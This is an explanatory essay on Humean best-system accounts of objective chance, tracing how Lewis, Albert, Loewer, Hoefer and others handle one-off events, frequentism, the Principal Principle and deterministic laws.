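# Humean best-system accounts of chance and unrepeatable historical events

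## Chance, belief and the problem of the single case

Humean best-system accounts of chance are philosophical theories about what makes it true that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or that an atom has some definite chance of decaying within a year. On these accounts, chances are the probabilities in the best summary of everything that ever happens, the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and agreement with actual events. They are named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who argued that we never find necessary connections in nature, only events that regularly follow one another. The American philosopher David Lewis worked out the first such account in the 1980s and 1990s. David Albert and Barry Loewer have since extended it to the physics of heat and entropy, and Carl Hoefer has rebuilt it around regularities that are useful to people. All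 these versions work best for things that happen often. An event that happens only once in history is harder to handle, because the summary describes patterns and a single event hardly forms one.

### Chance, credence and frequency

People use the word "probability" for several different things, including credence, relative frequency and chance. A credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who would pay up to 50 pence for a bet that returns a pound if a coin lands heads has a credence in heads of about 0.5, and a friend who knows more about the coin may have a different one. The relative frequency of heads is the number of heads in some group of tosses divided by the number of tosses. The chance of heads on a particular toss is supposed to be a fact about that toss, before it happens, that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Strictly speaking, it belongs to the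 whole chance setup, since the tosser, the air and the landing surface matter as well as the coin. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis held that we ascribe such chances to coins and atoms "quite regardless of whether there are any other similar coins or atoms". His later theory, however, makes the chance of one toss depend on a great deal that happens elsewhere.

Chance, frequency and credence are easy to confuse in the case of a radium atom because their values can be so close. The chance that a given radium atom decays within a year is roughly 0.0004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). In a large sample, about four atoms in ten thousand do decay each year, and a physicist who knows the chance will have a credence of 0.0004 that any particular atom will decay within the year. But someone who has never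 heard of radioactivity could have almost any credence, and the frequency in a sample could differ a little from the chance, just as a fair coin can land heads six times out of ten.

Chance may also apply to events that happen only once. Some cosmologists think it was a matter of chance whether our universe is open or closed (roughly, whether it expands for ever or eventually collapses), because quantum fluctuations could in principle have tipped it either way. A cosmologist might have a credence of 0.9 that it is open. Since there is only one universe, the frequency of open universes can only be 0 or 1. If there was also a chance of an open universe, it could have been 0.3, 0.7 or some other value, and we can't work out which from the cosmologist's credence or the frequency.

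A single case can belong to a repeatable kind of event, such as a dice roll. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, distinguishes general probabilities, which attach to kinds of event, from single-case probabilities, which attach to one event at one time and place. The general probability that a roll of two fair dice shows double six is always 1/36, but the single-case probability that a particular roll does so becomes either 0 or 1 once the dice have landed. Chances are single-case probabilities. Lewis's illustration is a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turnings, rises to 78% by 11:45, and stays at 100% from 11:49, when the walker arrives. When we speak of the chance of a past event, we therefore mean the chance it had at some earlier time.

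A roll of dice is a single case, but people have rolled dice many times. A one-off event belongs to a kind that occurs at most once in history, so whether an event is one-off depends on how we sort events into kinds. The American presidential election of 2020 was one of dozens of presidential elections but also the only one held in 2020, and it is not obvious which description should decide whether it was one-off.

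### What frequencies cannot supply

The simplest way to make chance an ordinary fact about the world is to identify it with relative frequency. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, wrote that probability "is nothing but that proportion". Philosophers call this position finite frequentism. If *k* of the *n* trials in a class have a certain outcome, the probability of that outcome in the class is *k*/*n*.

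The problem of the single case is that if probability is the relative frequency among actual trials, an event with only one trial can only have a probability of 0 or 1. On this view, a coin tossed once and then melted down had a probability of heads of 1 if it landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, however lopsided it was. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. A radioactive atom that is the only one of its kind has a probability of 1 of decaying at the exact moment it does.

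Equating chance with frequency also causes trouble when there is more than one trial. Two tosses allow only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times comes out biased. No finite class yields an irrational frequency, though physical theories assign irrational probabilities. A thousand tosses can also be described as one trial of the experiment "toss this coin a thousand times", and on a frequency view the single result of that trial had probability 1. Loewer's paper *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* finds the same difficulty in physics. In a quantum theory with chancy laws, the chances depend on the complete physical state of a system, and some of those states will occur once or never. The frequencies of outcomes following such states are 0, 1 or undefined, while the theory assigns those outcomes chances between 0 and 1.

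Even a long run of trials can mislead. If the chance of heads is *h* on each of *n* independent tosses, the chance of getting exactly *k* heads is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *h*^*k* × (1 − *h*)^(*n* − *k*).

A fair coin tossed ten times has about a 25% chance of landing heads exactly five times and about a 1% chance of landing heads exactly nine times. So in ten tosses, the frequency of heads will usually differ from the 50% chance of heads on each toss. More tosses make it more likely that the frequency is close to the chance, but some chance of a wide gap always remains. Lewis concluded that chance and frequency must be distinct, because if they were the same thing, there would be no chance of their differing.

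Some frequentists instead use hypothetical frequencies, identifying the probability with the frequency that would emerge if someone repeated the trial forever. Lewis replied that no particular sequence would emerge, because countless sequences with different frequencies might. The proposal is even stranger for a one-off event, because the event's probability would depend on an endless series of universes, or of repetitions of the year 2020. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite sequences, accepted that single cases have no probability, and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

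Frequentists must also decide which trials to count. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 55% of all men live to 80, compared with 68% of men who have never smoked and 48% of men with a certain heart condition. A man who has never smoked and has the condition belongs to all three classes, so frequentism supplies three probabilities of his living to 80 and no way to tell which is his. This is the reference class problem, and Ismael calls the choice among such general probabilities the most important practical problem in assigning a probability to a given event. If the class is narrowed to men who share everything relevant about him, including his birth year, town and diet, he eventually becomes its only member, and the frequency is 0 or 1 again.

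### The Principal Principle

Chance matters to people largely because they use it to decide how confident to be. Lewis made the connection exact with a rule that he named the Principal Principle, because it seemed to him to capture all we know about chance. In a slightly simplified notation it reads:

Cr(A | Ch(A) = x and E) = x

A is a proposition, such as that the coin lands heads at noon. "Ch(A) = x" is the proposition that the chance of A, at some given time, is x. E is any further information that is admissible at that time and compatible with the chance being x, and the vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Cr is a reasonable initial credence function, which gives the degrees of belief a rational person might have before learning anything about the world. Someone who starts from such beliefs, is sure that the chance of heads is 0.5 and has only admissible evidence should therefore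 believe to degree 0.5 that the coin will land heads.

Lewis drew the rule from a series of questions about a coin. A woman who is sure that the coin is fair might learn that its centre of mass is off, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. If she remains sure that the chance of heads is 50%, her credence in heads should remain 0.5. She is probably being stubborn, but the evidence bears on the toss only through the chance, so if it does not change her opinion of the chance, it should not change her credence in heads. Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. With credence 0.27 that the chance is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35% and 0.51 that it is 80%, the right credence in heads is (0.27 × 0.5) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.8) = 0.62.

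Information is admissible if it bears on an outcome only by bearing on the outcome's chance. The record of earlier tosses and facts about how the coin is made are admissible, but what someone sees after the coin has landed is not. Suppose the woman sees the coin land heads. She still knows that the chance of heads just before noon was 0.5. Let E be the proposition that the coin landed heads. E entails A, so by the ordinary rules of probability Cr(A | Ch(A) = 0.5 and E) is 1. Without a restriction on E, the Principle would require the same credence to be 0.5, which would contradict the probability calculus. It would also be bad advice, because someone who has seen a coin land heads should not doubt that it did.

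The more information counts as admissible, the more widely the Principle applies. If none did, it would never apply to anyone who had learned anything. Lewis did not define admissibility, but he thought that two large classes of information are generally admissible: facts about history up to the time of the chance, and facts about how chances depend on history. Facts about later chances can be inadmissible. In the labyrinth, a tip at 11:00 that the walker's chance will have dropped to 26% by 11:30 reveals bad luck that has not yet happened. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that philosophers do not agree on what counts as admissible, which leaves the content of the Principle partly open. This hardly matters for coins, but it matters a good deal to a Humean, for whom a statement of the chances already carries some information about the future. For that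 reason, Lewis eventually replaced the Principle with a revised version, the New Principle.

The formula does not mention repetition, so it applies to the proposition that the universe is open just as it does to a coin toss. Anyone who knew that the chance had been 0.3, and who had no inadmissible information, should believe the proposition to degree 0.3. A frequentist's probability of 0 or 1 could not guide belief in this way, because one would have to know how the event turned out before knowing its probability.

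Lewis showed how the Principle, together with the usual rule for updating beliefs, lets people learn about chances from outcomes. After enough tosses, nearly all of a reasonable person's credence goes to values close to the observed frequency. A single outcome shifts credence much less. If someone divides her credence equally between a chance of 0.3 and a chance of 0.7, and then sees the event occur, her credence becomes 0.3 in the lower value and 0.7 in the higher. A one-off event has no further trials, so any better evidence about its chance has to come from events of other kinds.

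### The Humean mosaic

Lewis's account of what chances are rests on Humean supervenience, which he introduced as the doctrine that the world consists of nothing but "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact" (quoted in Loewer 1996, *Humean Supervenience*). Each fact is about what some small region of space and time is like, such as whether it contains a particle with a certain charge or a field of a certain strength. The mosaic covers the past, present and future, and a description of it includes no laws, causes or chances.

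Humean supervenience is the thesis that everything else depends on the mosaic alone. If two possible worlds match in every particular fact, they also match in their laws, causal connections and chances. Similarly, two classes whose pupils have exactly the same marks cannot have different average marks. The thesis can be true even if no one could write out a definition of chance in terms of particular facts, since, as Lewis noted, some combinations of facts are too complicated for any finite description. In 1980 he very much wanted to believe the thesis, but he saw chance as a likely counterexample.

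Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, considers a world that contains only a thousand coin tosses, with 517 heads and 483 tails. Intuitively, the chance of heads in that world could be 0.5, 0.6, or even 0.9 if the results were a very unlikely run. A Humean has to deny this, because the tosses are the only facts in that world and they fix the chance. Simple frequentism would set the chance at 0.517, but a best-system account need not, because a rounder number may give a better summary of the tosses.

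The rival view holds that chances are primitive propensities. These are physical quantities, like mass or charge, and they measure how strongly a situation tends towards an outcome. On this view, two worlds could contain exactly the same events but differ in their chances, and a situation that arises only once can still have a propensity.

Humeans cannot appeal to any such quantity. For a one-off event, the mosaic contains at most one result of the relevant kind, and a chance based on that result alone would be 0 or 1. Schwarz describes the best-system account as a sophisticated descendant of the frequency view, and whatever advantage it has over that view must come from summarising the whole mosaic instead of counting within a single class. The question is whether that summary includes a chance for an event that happens only once.

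## Lewis: chances as part of the best summary of the world

### From laws to chances

Lewis's account of chance grew out of an older account of laws of nature. A Humean needs to distinguish the regularities in the mosaic that are laws from those that are accidents, without appealing to hidden necessities. Philosophers often compare the claim that no sphere of solid gold is ever a mile wide with the same claim about enriched uranium. Both are presumably true at all times and places, but the first looks like an accident, whereas the second follows from nuclear physics, since that much uranium would explode.

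In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that the laws are the fewest and simplest assumptions from which the whole order of nature would follow. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, refined this into the view that the laws follow from the axioms we would choose if we knew everything and organised it as simply as possible. Lewis took this up in *Counterfactuals* (1973) but dropped the reference to what anyone would choose. He considered deductive systems, which are sets of sentences together with everything that follows from them, and included only those whose sentences are all true. Some are simpler and some are more informative, and the best system is the one that best balances the two. A regularity is a law if it follows from the best system. The uranium regularity qualifies because it follows from principles that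 also cover a huge range of other facts. The gold regularity would need its own axiom, which would add very little information.

In this form the theory could not account for chances. In 1980, Lewis asked whether a theory of chance might be true because it best fits the whole pattern of outcomes in history. He concluded that it could not, because the pattern itself would have had some chance of not occurring. He also considered the idea that chances depend on earlier history in the same way in every possible world. That would have saved Humean supervenience, but then all perfectly reasonable people who knew all of history so far would need exactly the same degrees of belief about the future. Lewis found it hard to believe that reasonable people have so little leeway.

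He returned to the best-system idea in postscripts he added to the paper in 1986, although he still had no answer to his own objection. One postscript also corrected the theory of laws. If every atom of some radioactive element lasted, by luck, for exactly its expected lifetime, the 1973 theory would probably count this simple and exceptionless regularity as a law. To exclude it, Lewis admitted only systems that had never had any chance of being false. But this made the theory of laws depend on a prior notion of chance.

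In 1994, with a revised Principal Principle, Lewis let a single competition among systems determine both the laws and the chances. In a passage that Schwarz quotes, he writes that "the chances are what the probabilistic laws of the best system say they are". The earlier correction remains as a condition on which systems may compete, which Loewer sets out in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*. If a system assigns an outcome a probability below 1, it may not also contain the statement that the outcome occurs.

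### Simplicity, strength and fit

In Lewis's 1994 account, the competing systems can contain probabilities as well as plain statements of fact. One might include the sentence "a radium atom has a 0.5 probability of decaying within 1,600 years". Lewis compares the systems on simplicity, strength and fit.

Roughly, a system is simpler if it has fewer and shorter axioms. Simplicity therefore depends on the language, because anyone could invent a word that stood for an entire theory and then write the theory in one line. To prevent this, Lewis requires every system to use the same vocabulary of fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge. Some other Humeans reject this requirement.

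Schwarz argues that the strength of a law depends on what the world contains as well as on which possibilities the law rules out. "All Fs are Gs" is very informative about a world full of Fs but hardly informative about a world with two of them. Following the philosopher of physics John Earman, he adds that scientists most value the strength of dynamical laws, which allow them to work out a system's earlier and later states from its state at a single time. Schwarz imagines a world of a few thousand particles that obey deterministic laws, meaning laws that allow only one future for each complete state. Adding an exact description of every particle at one moment would make the system maximally informative, but nobody would say that the particles had to be arranged that way. Lewis allows the best system to include particular facts like these, but only the regularities it entails count as laws.

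Fit is the probability that a system assigns to the actual course of history. A system with no probabilities has perfect fit by stipulation, since all its statements are true. Adding probabilities usually makes a system weaker, because a probability of 0.5 for heads leaves open how the coin lands, but the system can be far simpler than one that lists every result.

Lewis gave no formula for weighing the three virtues against one another. He hoped that one system would be so far ahead that any sensible weighting would select it. He thought that if several systems were close rivals, our concepts of law and chance would have no clear application.

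Lewis's account explains chance by means of theories that already contain probabilities, but it avoids circularity by treating those probabilities at first as uninterpreted numbers. A candidate system contains a function that assigns numbers to propositions in accordance with the probability calculus, and one can calculate the number it assigns to the actual history without deciding what the numbers mean. Similarly, one could rank weather forecasters by comparing the percentages they announced with the days on which it rained, without any view on what a 30% probability of rain is. The numbers acquire a meaning only after the best system has been selected. To say that the chance of an outcome is 0.3 is then to say that the best system assigns it 0.3.

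### A world of ten events

Schwarz illustrates fit with a world that consists of ten events in a row, each with the outcome 0 or 1. Its entire history is 0111000011. He considers three theories of this world, called here the even, lopsided and sticky theories.

On the even theory, the events are independent and each outcome has a probability of 1/2, so the actual history has a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. The lopsided theory also treats the events as independent, but gives 1 a probability of 9/10 and 0 a probability of 1/10. Since the history contains five of each, its probability on this theory is (9/10)^5 × (1/10)^5, or about 0.000006. The even theory fits better by a factor of about 165 because its probabilities match the actual frequencies.

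On the sticky theory, outcomes tend to repeat. The probability of a 1 is 2/3 straight after a 1 and 1/3 otherwise, so the opening 0 has a probability of 2/3. Of the other nine events, six repeat the outcome before them, with a probability of 2/3 each, and three switch, with a probability of 1/3 each. The product is (2/3)^7 × (1/3)^3, or about 0.002. The sticky theory therefore fits the sequence roughly twice as well as the even theory.

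The sticky theory may still lose because it is more complicated. The even theory needs one number and treats every event alike. The sticky theory has to refer to the previous outcome, and it needs some provision for the first event, which has no predecessor. Lewis did not say how much added complexity a doubling of fit justifies, but statisticians have proposed a way to weigh the two. Schwarz points to the minimum description length framework, due to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, which in effect counts the binary digits needed to write down a theory and then encode the data with its help. By that measure, the sticky theory saves about one digit on the ten outcomes, and the extra rule surely takes more than that to state. In a longer history, the result could be different. If outcomes repeated 70% of the time over a thousand events, the sticky theory would save about 115 digits,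 which could easily be more than the rule adds. By this measure, a pattern belongs in the best system only if it recurs often enough to save more digits than it takes to state.

In a world of ten events, a list of the outcomes might beat all three theories, since it would be short and completely informative. Probabilities are more useful in a world like ours. A list of every radium atom's decay time would be far too long, and so would a table of how many atoms decayed in each interval. A physicist can instead write that an atom with half-life *h* has probability 2^(−*t*/*h*) of surviving for a time *t*. With a half-life of 1,600 years, half the atoms should decay within 1,600 years and three quarters within 3,200 years. The formula doesn't give each atom's decay time, but it describes much of the overall pattern in very few symbols.

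### Infinite histories

Lewis's definition of fit fails if history contains infinitely many chance events. Elga (2003), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, considers an endless series of coin tosses in which one tenth of the results are heads, scattered haphazardly among the tails. A system that gives heads a probability of 1/10 plainly suits this world better than one that gives it 1/2. If ten of the first hundred tosses land heads, the 1/10 system assigns those hundred results a probability about 10^16 times higher than the 1/2 system does. But the 1/2 system assigns the results of the first *n* tosses a probability of (1/2)^*n*, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. The whole series can't be more probable than its first *n* tosses, however large *n* is, so its probability is exactly 0. A similar argument gives 0 for the 1/10 system. The two systems therefore tie in fit,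 as do many others, including some that physicists have taken seriously.

This is the zero-fit problem. It can arise even without an infinite series, because radium's decay curve assigns probability 0 to an atom decaying at any exact instant.

Lewis hoped to avoid such zeros by using infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Elga proves that this does not help. Every ordinary probability function that assigns 0 to the actual history has many infinitesimal versions, which differ from it by at most an infinitesimal. For any infinitesimal, some version assigns it to the actual history. We could therefore pick a version of the 1/2 system that fits the world better than some version of the 1/10 system, even though only a tenth of the tosses land heads.

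Elga's own solution, which draws on work by the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, is to ask how probable a system makes the simple truths about history, rather than the whole of history. Simple truths are those that a short sentence in a suitable language can express. A world is typical relative to a system if the system gives none of these truths a probability of 0. In Elga's world, one such truth is that, from some toss onwards, the proportion of heads so far stays below 20%. The 1/10 system gives this a probability of 1, while the 1/2 system gives it a probability of 0, so the world is not typical relative to the 1/2 system. More generally, one system fits better than another if it gives predominantly higher probabilities to the simple truths.

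Elga does not define "predominantly", and he accepts that some pairs of systems may have no ranking. This is a minor drawback, since Lewis already relied on one system being far ahead of the rest. Elga's proposal also has a gap where theories give only the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and so give no probability to history as a whole. Elga suggests using the probability of history given its initial state, but Schwarz observes that this works only if the world had an initial state.

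### How chances depend on history

A best system contains general laws, but most chances that interest people concern particular events at particular times. Lewis connects the two with history-to-chance conditionals, which have the form "if history up to time *t* goes like this, then the chance at *t* of A is *x*." The "if" clause describes history up to *t* in complete detail. A world's complete theory of chance is the conjunction of all such conditionals that hold in it. If H is the actual history up to a given time and T is the theory of chance, then H and T together imply the chance at that time of every proposition that has one.

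These conditionals have to be stronger than the "if" of elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, a conditional about a history that never happens would be true whatever chances it gave. Lewis wants the conditionals to state what the chances would have been if history had gone differently.

Nobody could list all the chances one by one, so a usable theory has to generate them from general rules. Loewer's example is a version of quantum mechanics known as GRW, after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. In GRW, a mathematical object called the wave function gives the complete physical state of a system. It normally changes deterministically, but at any moment it has some chance of collapsing into a narrower form. These chances depend only on the present wave function, and one law fixes them for every possible wave function, including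 those that occur only once or never.

So, strictly speaking, every chance on Lewis's account belongs to a situation that never recurs. Two tosses of the same coin have different histories, since the second toss's history includes the first toss. If they have the same chance of heads, that is because the laws make the chance depend only on features that the two histories share. Lewis therefore does not face the kind of reference class problem that troubled frequentists. We do not need to put the man with a heart condition who has never smoked into one class or the other, because his heart, his lungs and everything else about him are already part of H, and the laws determine how much each of them matters.

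As time passes, more history goes into H and the chances change. If E is a complete description of what happens between an earlier and a later time, then

Ch_later(A) = Ch_earlier(A | E).

This is how the chance of reaching the centre of the labyrinth could fall to 26% and rise again to 78%. Lewis pictures the possibilities as a tree whose trunk is the past and whose branches are possible futures. Each stretch of branch is labelled with the chance, at the point where it begins, that history will go that way. We find the chance of a whole future by multiplying the numbers along its path, and the chance of a proposition by adding up the chances of all the futures in which it is true.

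Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, thinks that Lewis should not have made chance depend on time. If a fair coin landed tails yesterday, the chance of heads on that toss was 1/2 and still is, although we now have better information than the chance. Hoefer suspects that Lewis was still influenced by the propensity theorist's picture, in which a tendency is used up once it has produced an outcome. For a past event, this disagreement can look verbal, because what Hoefer calls the chance of heads is close to what Lewis calls the chance just before the toss. They also disagree about the setup to which the chance belongs, which for Lewis is the whole of history up to a moment and for Hoefer is usually something small and local, such as the flipping of a coin. An event with no repeatable local setup can therefore still have a chance on Lewis's account, but it is much less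 clear that it can on Hoefer's.

### A chance for a device built only once

To see how a one-off event gets a chance, imagine that an engineer builds a device, runs it once and destroys it, and that nobody ever builds anything like it again. The device contains three atoms of a radioactive isotope with a half-life of one hour. It fires at one o'clock if, and only if, all three atoms have decayed since noon.

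The best system has no law about devices of this kind, but we can work out the chance of firing from its law about the isotope, which is included because it summarises a vast number of other decays. Given that law and the state of the device at noon, each atom has a chance of 1/2 of decaying by one o'clock. If the decays are independent, the chance that all three occur is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The device is arranged to fire in exactly those futures, so at noon the chance of its firing is also 1/8. On Lewis's tree, there are eight equally likely combinations of decay and survival, and the device fires in one of them. If two decays were enough, it would fire in four of the eight, and the chance would be 1/2.

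Like any chance on this account, the chance of firing changes as the hour goes on. Suppose that by 12:20 one atom has decayed and the other two have not. Each remaining atom has a chance of about 0.37 of decaying in the 40 minutes left, so the chance of firing is about 0.37 × 0.37, or 0.14. If no atom has decayed by 12:20, the chance has dropped to about 0.05.

Lewis is careful about when one may simply multiply. The chance of the second decay must not depend on whether the first has occurred, or on any other detail of what happens along the way. For atoms kept well apart, this is a reasonable assumption. If a particle from one decay could set off another, we would have to multiply conditional chances instead:

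Ch(all three) = Ch(first) × Ch(second | first) × Ch(third | first and second).

The answer might then be larger than 1/8, but it would still come from general laws and not from a record of similar devices.

Loewer can therefore list the absence of a single-case problem among the attractions of Lewis's theory. A system assigns chances to propositions about particular events at particular times, whether or not similar events occur elsewhere. Evidence for such a chance can also come from other events. A physicist who has measured the isotope's half-life in a laboratory can work out the chance before the engineer switches the device on.

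The method requires the parts of the event to be common, even if the whole is not, or at least to be covered by a general law. If the three atoms were the only radioactive atoms in history and no wider law applied to them, the best system would need a special clause to assign them a chance of decay, and three decays probably would not justify the added complexity.

In principle, the method extends from atoms to historical events. Lewis thought that an ordinary coin toss is a chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance as the coin meets the air, though he was less sure that anyone could design a toss with a chance of exactly 50%. An election may be a chance process too. The chance of a particular candidate winning would be the total chance of all the physically possible futures in which that candidate wins. Nobody could calculate it,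 but on Lewis's account it has a definite value as long as the laws supply chances for those futures. That value might be very different from a pollster's estimate. If the same candidate won in almost every future that was physically possible on the eve of the election, the chance was close to 0 or 1, even if the polls were level.

### When the laws are deterministic

For Lewis, therefore, a one-off event has a chance strictly between 0 and 1 only if the fundamental laws are probabilistic and the chances they supply make a difference to whether the event occurs. Even in a world where radioactive decay is chancy, an engine that no decay could affect would have only one possible future.

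If the laws are deterministic, the first condition fails for everything. The argument uses the Principal Principle. Lewis counts past history and the laws as admissible, so the chance of A at a given time should equal the credence in A of a reasonable person who knows all of history up to that time and all the laws. Deterministic laws and that history together entail either A or its denial, so the credence, and therefore the chance, must be 1 or 0. In the 1986 postscripts, Lewis accepted that a deterministic world contains no other chances. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, describes the view that chances require indeterministic fundamental laws as common and influential, and argues against it.

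Hoefer thinks that this is a disaster for Lewis. Nobody knows whether the fundamental laws are deterministic. The success of quantum mechanics gave Lewis some reason to think they are not, but Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, and we may never be able to tell which version is true. If the best system turned out to be deterministic, a lottery ticket or a hand of cards would have no chance of winning other than 0 or 1. Hoefer thinks there are obviously objective probabilities in lotteries and card games, and possibly even in his rate of success at catching the 9:37 train. He argues that if a theory leaves their existence unsettled until the final physics is discovered, it must be about something other than these probabilities. He points out that almost no philosopher would say that whether causation is real depends on what the laws turn out to be.

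Lewis gave a partial reply in the postscripts, where he offered determinists what he called counterfeit chance. Roughly, this is the credence that a reasonable person would have after learning everything about a situation that it is feasible to find out beforehand. No feasible investigation reveals how a well-tossed coin will land, so the counterfeit chance of heads is about 1/2 even if physics is deterministic, and gamblers need not change how they bet. The drawback is that counterfeit chances depend on what counts as feasible, and may have no definite value until somebody settles that. A Lewisian could compare this with simultaneity, which remained a useful everyday notion after physicists discovered that distant events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference.

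That reply seems fair, but it concedes a lot. The frequency of heads in a long series of tosses is the same whether the underlying laws are GRW's or Bohm's, and expecting heads about half the time is equally useful. Humeans think that chances are nothing over and above patterns in the mosaic, so it is odd for them to say that this pattern amounts to a chance under GRW's laws but only to a counterfeit chance under Bohm's.

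Hoefer also attacks the argument from determinism itself. He argues that a complete history and deterministic laws together entail the outcome, so they should be as inadmissible as a glimpse of the coin after it has landed. If so, the Principal Principle does not force the chance to be 0 or 1. Hoefer seems to be right, but this shows only that determinism is compatible with intermediate chances. A Lewisian still needs a reason for the best system to contain probabilities when the laws and the initial state already fix every outcome. Hoefer suggests that adding some probabilities may make the system stronger, because deterministic laws without initial conditions entail almost nothing about what actually happens. Albert and Loewer develop this idea by adding a probability distribution over the initial states of the universe.

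Lewis himself, however, held that if atomic decay is deterministic, the chance that the engineer's device would fire was 0 or 1 all along. The physicist who put it at 1/8 would then have been wrong about the chance, even though no measurement anyone could have made at noon would have improved the estimate.

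## Albert and Loewer: one probability distribution over all of history

If the laws are deterministic, Lewis has to hold that the engineer's device had a chance of 0 or 1 of firing. David Albert and Barry Loewer, two American philosophers of physics, think that a Humean can allow chances in between. They supplement the deterministic laws with a single probability distribution over the exact states in which the universe could have begun. Each exact beginning leads to only one history, so a distribution over beginnings is also a distribution over histories. Any event that physics can describe then has a probability, even if it happens only once.

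Albert and Loewer call this system the Mentaculus, after a notebook in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man* in which a deranged minor character draws a probability map of the universe. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Loewer admits that the name is a little self-mocking, but he and Albert mean the theory seriously.

### What deterministic laws leave open

Albert's *Physics and Chance* (2015) begins with a rock travelling through empty space in a world that obeys Newton's laws. Those laws allow the rock to swerve suddenly or to fall apart into statuettes of the British royal family. Each of these outcomes would follow from some arrangement of the rock's particles. We rightly ignore such possibilities, and our reason must be that the arrangements that would produce them are extremely improbable.

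Ice raises the same problem. Loewer (2011) points out in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics* that if we know only that an ice cube is in a pail of warm water, we can infer almost nothing from the dynamical laws about the pail an hour later. The laws allow the ice to melt, but they also allow it to grow while the water gets warmer. They apply to the microstate, which is the exact position and momentum of every particle, whereas "an ice cube in warm water" describes only a macrostate. As Frigg (2008) explains in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, a great many microstates can belong to the same macrostate, though each belongs to only one.

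In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann found a way to compare them. The microstate of *N* particles is a point in phase space, which has three dimensions for each particle's position and three for its momentum, or 6*N* in all. A macrostate is a region of this space, and its entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the region's volume. By volume, almost all of the region for "an ice cube in warm water" consists of microstates that lead to melting. If we treat volume as probability, the ice will almost certainly melt.

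The same reasoning also works backwards. The basic laws allow every process to run in reverse, so in most of the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube, the cube was even more melted ten minutes ago. The reasoning therefore implies that it probably was more melted then, which we know is wrong. Albert and Loewer, like many physicists, solve this problem by making an assumption about how the universe began.

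### The three postulates

The Mentaculus has three parts, which Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, sets out for a world of classical particles:

1. The dynamical laws, which determine how each microstate changes over time.
2. The Past Hypothesis, on which the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy.
3. The Statistical Postulate, on which the probability distribution over the microstates in that initial macrostate is uniform.

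"Uniform" means that a region's probability is proportional to its volume. If a set of microstates takes up a fifth of the initial macrostate's volume, the probability that the universe began in one of them is 1/5. Any single microstate has a probability of 0, just as a dart thrown at random has a probability of 0 of hitting one exact point.

The Past Hypothesis solves the problem of the half-melted ice cube. Most microstates compatible with the cube alone have a past in which it was more melted, but very few of those also trace back to a low-entropy beginning.

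Albert considers what follows if Boltzmann's probabilities are literally true, rather than merely useful for predicting temperatures and pressures. The distribution and the laws would then give "a unique and determinate probability-value to every formulable proposition" about the physical world. The physics of heat would not have its own limited probabilities, because the same distribution that makes melting likely would also assign a probability to everything else.

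### What the distribution adds to the best system

In *Determinism and Chance*, Loewer (2001) describes a "paradox of deterministic probabilities". Karl Popper shared Lewis's view that deterministic laws rule out objective probabilities between 0 and 1, so such probabilities seem to describe only our ignorance. But physicists use them to explain why ice melts, and our ignorance of where the water molecules are doesn't cause the melting. Loewer also finds it incredible that a generalisation such as "ice melts in warm water" could be a law because of anybody's degrees of belief.

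Some physicists have tried to derive the uniform distribution from the principle that it is rational to treat possibilities equally if we know nothing that favours one over another. Albert replies that there are many ways to treat infinitely many possibilities equally. For example, if we measure the stretch of numbers from *a* to *b* by *b* − *a*, the upper half of the range from 0 to 1 is as large as the lower half, but if we measure it by *b*² − *a*², the upper half is three times as large. Ignorance gives us no reason to choose one measure over the other. Loewer adds that the principle would lead us to the same distribution whatever the world was like, so even in a world where entropy had always decreased, we would judge a decrease overwhelmingly unlikely.

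A best-system account ties the distribution to what actually happens. The universe's initial microstate is part of the Humean mosaic, so a system can gain strength by describing it. An exact description of every particle would be far too long, but a system that left out the initial state would imply almost nothing about rocks and ice. The Past Hypothesis and the uniform distribution take a couple of sentences to state, and they add all of thermodynamics to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, which credits the argument to Loewer, presents this combination as the best trade-off between simplicity and strength for a world like ours.

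Albert illustrates the idea with someone in a hurry who asks God for a short and useful description of the world. God recites the laws of motion and explains that the exact initial condition would take too long to describe, but that it was the sort of condition one would have been rational to bet on if it had been picked at random according to Boltzmann's distribution. The probabilities compactly describe the one initial condition there was, though nothing actually picked it.

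The distribution also makes correct predictions outside thermodynamics, including how often small systems briefly break its second law, how specks of dust jerk about when air molecules hit them, and in which directions pencils fall when someone balances them on their points. Albert stresses that these successes depend on largely different features of the distribution, so each is separate evidence for it. He conjectures that it covers everything we call random or coincidental, including events in biology and economics, though he concedes that his only evidence for this is "small intimations" from cases like the pencils.

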